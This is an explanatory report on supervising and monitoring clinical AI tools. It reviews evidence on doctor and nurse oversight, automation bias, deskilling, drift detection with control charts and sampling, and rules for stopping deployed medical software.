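Some services use a form of oversight between live and later review. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan. A doctor must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. This lets one doctor follow several chats, but a patient may act on a bad reply before anyone corrects it. In India, a WhatsApp chatbot called ASHABot answers questions from community health workers, who have only a few weeks of training. If it can't answer a question, it sends it to several nurse-midwives and builds a reply from their votes. The nurse-midwives spend time only on the questions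 ASHABot passes on, so the arrangement depends on the software detecting when it can't answer.

A village clinic could also split supervision between a nurse and the distant doctor. The nurse could stay with the patient during the chat, where she can see what the typed answers leave out, and have clear authority to stop the chat and phone for help. The doctor could then review the file before the patient receives any advice. Neither AMIE study tested this combination.

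### What comes after the first studies

Google has announced a nationwide randomised study in virtual care, but no results appear to be public yet. Such a study could compare patients who use the AI with patients who don't, which the Boston clinic's trial couldn't do because all its patients used the AI. It would be most useful if it measured the doctors' time and the patients' later health as well as the quality of the conversation.

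The consultations that doctors supervise are also likely to change. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) describe Google DeepMind's research on an "AI co-clinician" that could assist doctors and patients under a physician's authority. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* points to systems that see and hear the patient. The transcript of a text chat contains everything the patient told the AI, but in a video consultation the AI may draw a conclusion from a cough or a grimace that the written record leaves out. A reviewer would then need the recording, and watching it in full would take as long as the consultation did. The AI could mark the few seconds behind each important finding, which would help the reviewer check those findings but wouldn't help with finding anything the AI had missed.

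### From every case to a sample

Utah is piloting Doctronic's AI prescription renewals in stages. Under the draft agreement, a doctor approves every case for the first 250 patients. Early accounts described the 250 as a separate quota for each class of drug, which is safer because a good record with blood pressure tablets would be little evidence of how the AI handles asthma inhalers.

In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, and reviewers considered 69% of those hand-overs appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

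| | Doctors agreed | Doctors disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| AI passed the request to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 |

The 87 unnecessary hand-overs wasted time, but the 65 disputed renewals matter more, because in a later stage those prescriptions would reach the pharmacy before any doctor had looked at them. How dangerous that would be depends on why the doctors disagreed. An overdue blood test is a much smaller problem than a drug that interacts badly with another one the patient takes, but both lower a single agreement rate by the same amount.

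The 91% is also less impressive than it looks, because most requests are probably fine. If "inappropriate" hand-overs are those the doctor would have renewed, the doctors favoured renewal in 742 of the 1,000 cases. A program that approved everything would then have agreed with them 74% of the time.

Even complete agreement between the doctor and the AI doesn't prove that the consultations are safe. The doctor sees only what the AI asked about, and she may be inclined to accept its recommendation. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether patients stayed well. Utah could assess safety better by having some doctors decide before they see the AI's recommendation, phoning a sample of patients a few weeks later, and checking for hospital visits.

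A sample of 250 renewals is small for deciding to stop checking them in advance. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After another 1,000 renewals with no dangerous ones, that upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. Both limits assume that the reviewers would recognise a dangerous renewal.

After seven months, the dispute over the pilot's legal basis was unresolved and the pilot was still in its first stage, so its published results can't show how well the AI works without a doctor checking every decision.

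Results from prescription renewals wouldn't apply to diagnosis anyway. When a patient asks for a renewal, a doctor has already diagnosed the condition and chosen the drug, and the patient has already taken it. The AI mainly has to look for a reason not to continue, and it can pass the request on if it finds one. A patient with a new pain could have any of hundreds of conditions, and there may be no earlier decision to rely on.

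A fixed number of checked cases is a particularly weak test for rare diseases. If a dangerous disease affects 1 in 1,000 of a clinic's patients, there is a 78% chance that none of the first 250 will have it. The AI could pass the first stage with a perfect record and still miss the first patient who has the disease. A diagnostic service that wants to reduce its checks should do so one complaint at a time, and add test cases of the rare diseases it most needs to catch. Patients whose symptoms don't fit a familiar pattern should keep going to a doctor, no matter how well the AI has done with other patients.

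## Do human overseers catch the AI's mistakes?

Every kind of supervision depends on a person noticing when the AI is wrong and leaving it alone when it is right, and people fail at both. A clinician with automation bias may follow bad advice despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt her, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. The opposite failure, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance and similar biases in ten of them. It also describes clinicians who dismissed alerts, and others who lost trust in a system after seeing it make an error, even though it was performing as well as expected.

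### When review adds errors

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI gets 5% of cases wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of its errors, but she also wrongly overrides 3% of its correct answers. In 10,000 cases:

| | AI was wrong (500) | AI was right (9,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts the answer | 300 errors remain | 9,215 correct answers remain |
| Reviewer overrides it | 200 errors corrected | 285 new errors |

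The patients end up with 585 wrong answers, compared with 500 if nobody had reviewed them. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *o* the share of correct answers she overrides, then

$$\text{final error rate} = e(1-c) + (1-e)\,o = 0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.03 = 5.85\%$$

Review reduces the number of errors only if *e* is greater than *o*/(*c* + *o*), which is 7% for this reviewer. If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases, she would cut the error rate to 8.7%. The same reviewer can therefore reduce errors with a mediocre system but add them with a better one. A JAMA essay, summarised by Medical Economics, similarly argues that where AI alone consistently does better than people alone, it also does better than the two together.

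But the calculation treats all errors as equal. If each error a reviewer catches would have done twice as much harm as each one she adds, her review is worth having. And an AI that does better than doctors on average may still do worse on unfamiliar diseases, where a clinic most needs a reviewer. Even so, when doctors reviewed AMIE's work in the study with actors, raters thought the doctors' edits worsened the diagnosis more often than they improved it.

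### The trial in Kenya

The best evidence from real patients comes from AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors. AI Consult reverses the usual roles by checking the clinician's work. Each time she finishes a section of the patient's record, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o reads her notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice she can open or ignore, and red opens a pop-up she has to acknowledge before she continues. She still oversees the software, because she decides whether it is right.

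Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool advised her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and says the rest is seldom wrong.

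*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult with 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had access to it. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Doctors who didn't know which group a patient belonged to then decided whether treatment had failed. Treatment counted as failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

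Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, however, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which suggests fewer failures with the AI, although the interval includes no difference.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

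The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and the two groups of patients ended up unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the AI group will look worse overall even if the tool helps at every clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

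| | With AI: failures / patients | Without AI: failures / patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 / 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 / 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 / 400 (0.75%) | 10 / 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both | 33 / 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 / 1,400 (1.9%) |

The failure rate is a quarter lower with AI at each clinic, but higher with AI when the clinics are combined. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain this reversal, but the likeliest cause is that most of the AI patients went to the clinic with more failures. The adjusted analysis mainly compares patients within the same clinic. It also allows for some clinicians having more failures than others, so that one busy clinician doesn't dominate the result.

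The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it doesn't show that the tool works. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and a smaller benefit is hard to detect when failures are so rare. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the radio programme that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the 14 results are not independent evidence that the tool works.

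The trial also can't rule out rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group were hospitalized or died, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

A panel of six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%, and neutral in the rest. The panel also judged whether clinicians had been justified in following or not following the advice.

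| Clinician's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **284** | **716** |

The panel considered only 28.4% of the decisions justified. In nearly all the decisions it criticised, clinicians had followed the advice only partly or not at all. Under-reliance was a much bigger problem in these records than automation bias, but so little of the advice was unsafe that clinicians had few opportunities to follow unsafe advice.

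These judgements may be too harsh on the clinicians. The panel doctors worked from records, while the clinicians saw their patients in person. A clinician may have known that a patient couldn't afford a test, or may have examined the patient without writing it down. The panel also read the AI's advice, which could have biased them towards it. Still, they disagreed with 92% of the decisions to ignore an alert, and missing information seems unlikely to explain all of that.

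The panel reviewed only red alerts, so it couldn't measure how often clinicians missed something because the software gave them a green signal. To find those omissions, reviewers would also have to examine visits without alerts.

### Fewer errors in the notes

An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), had a more impressive headline result. It compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda clinics. Doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

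The studies differ most in what they counted. Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Combined with the percentages, those figures imply that without AI, about a third of visits had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error. Few of these errors can have led to the kind of failure the later trial counted, since only 2% of patients had one. Alastair Denniston, who worked on the trial, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better on their own.

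Better records may also make care look more improved than it is. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, and the version in the trial let them copy its suggestions into the record. A doctor who grades the notes will see a fuller history and a tidier plan, whether or not the patient got better treatment. In the trial, the odds of a better rating from the panel for the diagnosis and the treatment plan were about 70% higher for the AI group's notes. But the trial found no clear improvement in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever or diagnosed high blood pressure and malnutrition.

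Clinicians also had more encouragement to use the tool in the earlier study. Penda promoted it, and the tool's effect grew after the promotion began. In the trial, clinicians could follow or ignore the advice and had no extra incentive to use it. The studies also had different sponsors. OpenAI employees helped write the 2025 paper. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical help. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

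The two studies had more similar results for patients. In 2025, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said in follow-up calls that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could also be due to chance.

### From Nairobi to a village

Penda's clinics resemble a remote clinic in that clinicians without a medical degree see a wide range of conditions, often with no specialist to consult. Two of the trial's lessons probably apply in a village too: staff may ignore good advice, and better notes don't guarantee healthier patients.

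Penda's clinics differ greatly from remote ones. They are urban and private, and the software depends on records stored online. Penda also audits its clinicians' work and gives them regular feedback, which Agweyu and colleagues think left less room for improvement. A village clinic with weaker care might therefore gain more from the tool. It might also gain less, since advice to order a test or refer a patient is useless without a laboratory or transport, and a nurse with less training than a clinical officer may find it harder to recognise bad advice. Only a trial in remote clinics could show which effect is larger.

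### Clinicians given wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias directly by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half got unaltered advice, while the others got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

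The doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If it didn't lower their scores in the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

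Experience helps overseers catch the AI's mistakes, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
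|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The evidence on nurses is the most relevant to a village clinic, but there is little of it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which most participants were nurses. Participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. Asking staff whether they trust the software is therefore a poor way to find out whether they follow its advice. The same paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgement. A nurse may be unable to check advice outside her training the way a dermatologist can check a skin diagnosis.

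Inexperienced staff, who are most vulnerable to bad AI advice, may also benefit most from good advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites research in which junior readers improved more than senior ones with AI. In a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct feedback raised students' accuracy by 13.0 points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 9.6. At those rates, the software would have to be wrong in about 58% of cases before it lowered students' accuracy overall. Automation bias is therefore a reason to find and fix the software's errors, but not usually to withhold a good system from inexperienced staff.

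Nobody has yet run a comparable experiment on live ultrasound, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. Mistakes may be harder to catch there, because the person who checks the AI's answer also produces the image it reads. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and its advice didn't improve the operators' decisions about biopsies. A nurse who gets a poor image may also get a wrong answer from the software, and she has only that image to check it against.

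### Do clinicians lose their skills?

An overseer needs to be able to do the job without the AI, both to catch its mistakes and to take over when the connection fails. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on certain days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and in the three months after.

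In colonoscopies done without AI, the 19 doctors, averaging about 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and concentrated less without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when using AI.

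The study doesn't prove that the software caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The later patients may have been different and the doctors more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of their searching.

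Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients whose colonoscopies used AI. That is also below the earlier 28.4%, although such software usually raises detection in trials. A change in the patients or the working day could have lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas per patient, the kind that matters most for preventing cancer, hardly changed.

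By contrast, a study by Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its rooms, and found no decline in doctors' performance without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, describes the findings as reassuring. Penda's clinicians may even have learned from AI Consult. During the 2025 study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. The clinicians may have become better at their work, or just learned to write notes that triggered fewer red alerts.

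The evidence that doctors lose skills is suggestive but weak, and it comes from doctors who learned their work long before AI arrived. A nurse who trains with the software from her first day might never acquire the skill. A clinic can guard against both problems by having staff assess some patients without the software and comparing their answers with a specialist's.

### Can anything make reviewers better?

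One proposal is to show the reviewer how uncertain the AI is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a score for each piece of advice. The score was based on ratings by three language models from different families. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

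That is a promising result, but the conditions favoured the warnings. The researchers had inserted the errors, so the other models were unlikely to share them. In practice, models often make the same mistake, particularly with a disease missing from all their training data, and the light would then be green. A probability shown to a nurse also has to be calibrated for her clinic. A general warning may not be enough, since the review of imaging tools cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable.

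Another proposal is to have clinicians record their own opinion before they see the AI's. Participants in the radiography experiment did this, and incorrect feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points overall, so the practice doesn't eliminate automation bias. How much the practice helped is unknown because the experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first.

A service can measure its reviewers by recording their opinions as well as the AI's. The thyroid review recommends storing the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then examining changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Two clinicians with the same final accuracy may need different help if one accepts bad advice and the other rejects good advice. Forming an independent first opinion takes time, so a remote doctor with 36 files a day could do it for four of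 them, chosen at random, and read the AI's draft first for the rest.

A service can also plant test cases with known answers among the real ones. In some the AI's answer should be wrong and in others correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The service needs a fairly large number of planted errors to estimate how often a reviewer catches them. If a doctor catches 8 of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. With 40 out of 100, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%. The service has to remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them, and should tell reviewers that such cases exist.

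The trials show that planting errors can measure automation bias, but they don't show that it makes reviewers more alert in everyday work. Half of the cases in the two ChatGPT trials contained errors, whereas the Kenyan panel found only 4.2% of the advice in red alerts unsafe. A reviewer who sees a hundred good answers in a row may check the next one less carefully than a doctor in a short experiment.

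If the tests show that a reviewer overrides too many correct answers, a second person could check her overrides. In the invented example above, this would add 485 checks per 10,000 cases. If the second person makes the right choice in 80% of them, the final error rate falls from 5.85% to 4.0%, which is better than the AI alone. Urgent referrals shouldn't wait for this check. It also wouldn't catch the 300 errors that the first reviewer accepted, and catching more of those would probably require more time per case.

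A limit on workload could provide that time. Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour. If 35% to 45% of visits produce a red alert, as in the 2025 study, the team must handle two or three alerts an hour on top of its ordinary work. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians might start to ignore alerts if the software raised too many, so Penda stopped it giving a red alert for every missing detail in a patient's history. Fewer alerts can mean more missed problems, so the threshold has to balance that risk against the risk that clinicians ignore alerts.

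None of these trials varied the number of cases a clinician handled, so they can't show how many a clinician can safely handle. A service could find its own limit by comparing how many planted errors its doctors catch on quiet and busy days, or in the first and last hours of a shift. If they catch far fewer when they are busy or tired, the service should send them fewer cases, even if patients wait longer.

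## How is a deployed system monitored, and when should it be stopped?

Post-deployment monitoring means continuing to measure a system's accuracy and effects once it is in routine use. A system can become less accurate after launch, even if its code stays the same, because the patients, cameras or local diseases have changed.

### What changes, and where it shows

| What changes | Example | Where it is likely to show first |
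|---|---|---|
| Patients | An outreach van brings in older people | More unreadable pictures, a different flag rate |
| Camera | Someone scratches the lens or buys a new model | More unreadable pictures from one device |
| Operator | A trained nurse leaves | More unreadable pictures from one person |
| Software version | The vendor installs an update | A jump in the flag rate at every clinic on the same day |
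| Diseases | A new infection reaches the district | More abstentions, more overrides, patients who come back no better |
| Connections | A hospital renames a type of scan | The number of cases falls, perhaps to zero |

The flag rate is the share of patients whom the software flags, and overrides are answers that clinicians reject.

The last row of the table comes from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how a weekly email of run counts showed that two of them had stopped working. One traces nerve fibres in brain scans, and the system had stopped sending it those scans after staff changed the scan's label. The other outlines the prostate, and a change to the hospital's computer systems had cut it off. The team retired this second algorithm because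 a newer model could do the same job. Neither algorithm had given a wrong answer, so a team that measured only accuracy would have missed both failures.

Most signals have several possible causes. A lower flag rate may mean that patients are healthier or that the software is missing more disease. Fewer overrides may mean that the software has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it. At Mayo, one new user clicking on the wrong algorithm's output caused a sudden rise in the number of results radiologists were handling.

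Totals can also hide a local failure, just as *TRIAGE* warns that they can hide failures in groups of patients. Suppose 20 equally busy clinics each flag 14% of patients, and a faulty camera cuts the rate at one of them to 4%. The overall rate falls only to 13.5%. A service should therefore monitor each clinic, camera and patient group separately.

### Counting missed cases

Confirmed diagnoses are the best way to check the software's accuracy, but services rarely get them for patients it clears, for example in retinopathy screening. Among 10,000 people of whom 5% have the disease, a fall in the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80% would double the missed cases from 50 to 100. At 90% specificity, the share of people it flags would fall only from 14% to 13.5%.

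| | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 450 | 400 |
| Ill people cleared | 50 | 100 |
| Healthy people flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Healthy people cleared | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| Flag rate | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 32% | 30% |
| Missed cases expected in 500 re-readings | 2.9 | 5.8 |

The number of missed patients doubles, but the figures the service can see barely change. The flag rate falls by half a point, just as it did when one camera failed.

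Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider the same problem for software that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually find reporting errors by comparing one radiologist's reading with another's, which they can't do if no radiologist reads the image. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays the software classifies as normal. They doubt that incident reports would be enough, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

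A random sample has to be large to be useful. In the example, 500 re-readings would find about three missed cases before the fall in sensitivity and six after it. If the service investigates whenever it finds six or more, it has only about a 50% chance of detecting the fall, and a 7% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With 2,000 re-readings and a threshold of 18 missed cases, it would have an 88% chance of detecting the fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Re-reading 2,000 photographs at a minute each would take a specialist about 33 hours.

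The specialist also makes mistakes. If she wrongly sees disease in 2% of healthy photographs, 500 re-readings will produce about ten false "misses" as well as the three real ones. Somebody has to settle those disagreements by reading the photographs again or examining the patients.

Missed cases often score just below the threshold, so sampling more heavily there finds more of them. Suppose 860 of the 8,600 cleared people have scores near the threshold, and this group includes 30 of the 50 missed cases. A specialist who reads 400 photographs from this group and 100 from the rest will find about 14 missed patients instead of three. That helps those patients and gives the developer more errors to study. But it makes the estimate of the total less precise, because each missed case found among the other 7,740 people represents about 77 people. The method also does little to find patients with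 an unfamiliar disease, whose scores may be far from the threshold. To find more missed patients and still estimate their total number well, a service should keep a reasonably large random sample and add near-threshold cases to it.

Later hospital records can supply some of the missing diagnoses without any re-reading. If 40% of missed patients reach a hospital within a year, and the service can match hospital records to its own, it will learn of about 20 missed cases at the higher sensitivity and 40 at the lower. That difference is much easier to detect than the difference between three and six. But the results come a year late, some of the disease may have developed after the test, and the records omit patients who never reach a hospital, who are often those living furthest away.

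### Six hundred thousand screenings in India

In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the first large check of an approved eye-screening AI in routine use. The system, ARDA, is the one Google tested in Thailand. Aravind Eye Hospitals and partner clinics in Tamil Nadu had used it to screen more than 600,000 people. The study's authors include staff from Aravind, Google and Google's sister company Verily.

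About once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023, the team randomly sampled photographs, including those of people the software had cleared. The final set had one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites, and 38% of the patients came from rural sites. Three American eye specialists graded each photograph, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed.

| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | Sight-threatening disease, including swelling at the centre of vision |
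|---|---|---|
| Cases according to the specialists | 146 | 398 |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| Cases not referred | 0% | 3.7% |

The software graded four of the severe cases as moderate, but the programme also refers patients with moderate disease, so those patients were still referred. Everyone whose pictures the software couldn't read was also referred. This helps explain how the programme missed none of the 146 severe cases even though sensitivity was 97%.

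These are very good results, and they come from the kind of service that most needs the software. But zero missed cases out of 146 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease. At a 2% miss rate, it would have missed about 450 others.

The study also provides little evidence about drift, although drift was one of the reasons for doing it. The main results pool four and a half years of data, and the samples contained only about eight severe cases a quarter, so the average could hide a serious loss of sensitivity in one year or at one site.

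Requiring agreement among the graders makes the reference standard more reliable, but it may exclude the hardest photographs. The specialists saw only photographs, so they could also have missed swelling, or disease at the edge of the retina that the photographs didn't capture. The software rejected 20.9% of photographs as unreadable for retinopathy, while the specialists rejected 13.1%. Among people over 60, about a third of photographs were unreadable.

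Brant and colleagues recommend that every company publish this kind of check, though they acknowledge the resources it requires. This one used three graders per photograph and needed more than 13,000 readings. A clinic could not do that alone, but a national programme or a vendor with 600,000 patients can.

### Telling a trend from a bad week

Weekly figures vary by chance, so a service needs a way to decide which changes deserve attention. A control chart plots each week's figure against its usual average, with limits that chance alone will rarely cross. For a rate with average *p̄*, measured in *n* patients a week, the usual limits are

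$$\bar p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

If a network screens 400 people a week and normally flags 14%, the control limits are about 9% and 19%. If a new camera doubles the share of healthy people who get a false alarm, from 10% to 20%, the flag rate rises to 23.5%, and the chart will probably show the problem in the first week. The fall in sensitivity described above changes the flag rate by only half a percentage point, which the chart will almost never reveal. Control charts of the flag rate are useful for finding faulty equipment and updates, but they can't replace re-reading.

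A village clinic that screens 20 people a week would have limits of 0% and 37%, which are too wide to be useful. The clinic can combine several weeks of data, or a central team can watch many clinics at once, but more charts mean more false alarms. Tracking five signals at each of 40 clinics takes 200 charts, which with these limits will produce about one false alarm in total every two weeks.

Small, lasting changes show up sooner on a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart. Each week the service takes the new figure *x*, subtracts an allowance *k* and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero:

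$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Suppose a clinic group photographs 200 people a week and 8% of the pictures are unreadable. Then a lamp starts to fail, and the rate gradually rises to 11%. An ordinary control chart, with its upper limit near 14%, takes about nine weeks on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart that keeps a running total of the excess over 9.5%, and raises an alarm when the total reaches eight percentage points, takes about six weeks and rarely gives a false alarm.

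Researchers have applied the same idea to images. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CheXstray, which combines scanner settings, the model's probabilities and a numerical summary of each X-ray into one measure of drift. Such a measure can detect drift without waiting for diagnoses, but it shows only that something has changed, and the change may be harmless. Mayo's team gets an alert whenever a new scanner model appears, and then has to check whether the algorithm still works on it.

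### Before launch and after each update

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the software reads real cases but nobody acts on its answers. This can reveal missing images, slow connections and a flag rate far from what the developer promised, before any of these can harm a patient. It also provides baseline figures for the control charts. Mayo launches its software in similar steps. Its team first checks that the right scans reach the algorithm and that results come back fast enough. Volunteer radiologists then try it in their ordinary work before everyone gets it.

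When software is tested silently, with its answers hidden from the nurse, a village with no specialist may have no diagnosis to compare those answers with, so a remote doctor has to review a sample of them. The doctor should also review immediately any case the software marks as urgent, because it would be wrong to leave a possible emergency unread for the sake of a test. Silent testing can't show whether a nurse will follow the advice, ignore it or stop phoning the doctor.

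Brant and colleagues warn that an update meant to improve a model can make it worse. As with a tuberculosis threshold, the service can check for this by running each new version on stored local cases with known diagnoses. It should compare the two versions case by case as well as in total. If the old version found 90 of 100 ill patients and the new one finds 91, the new one may still miss eight whom the old one found. Those eight might all have the same kind of disease or come from the same clinic.

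Software on a distant server can change without anybody at the clinic knowing. A service should therefore require notice of every update, record the version number with each result and keep the right to go back to the previous version. It should also withhold its test cases from the vendor, because a model trained on them would pass the test without performing any better on new patients.

### Rules for stopping

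*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* reports that many institutions use AI without a lasting plan for monitoring it, and calls for a named owner and "stop rules". A service should write these rules before launch, because by the time something goes wrong, it will have paid for the software and come to depend on it, and will easily find reasons to delay stopping it. The thresholds below are illustrative and use the earlier example.

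| What happens | What the service does |
|---|---|
| A clinic sends no cases for two working days | Phones the clinic and checks the connection |
| Unreadable pictures exceed the control limit | Checks the camera, the room and the operator |
| The software version changes without notice | Stops clearing patients automatically until the stored cases have passed |
| Specialists find 6 or 7 missed cases in 500 re-readings | Re-reads another 1,500 within a month |
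| Specialists find 8 or more | Sends every cleared case to a distant doctor |
| Results have gone to the wrong patients | Stops the software at every clinic immediately |

If the software is working normally, chance alone will produce eight or more missed cases in about 1% of samples, so a rule to stop at eight will seldom interrupt a good service.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists reviewing, recalibrating, retraining, restricting or withdrawing a system as options, depending on the risk. Most of these leave the software running. Restriction is often the best first step for screening, because the software can keep flagging patients while people take over clearing patients.

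When to stop the software also depends on what would replace it. At 80% sensitivity, the software in the example still finds 400 of the 500 ill people. If remote doctors can read the photographs instead, the service should switch to them while it looks for the fault. If the only alternative is no screening at all, switching the software off would leave all 500 undiagnosed. Software that recommends drugs is different, because a wrong prescription can leave a patient worse off than no prescription.

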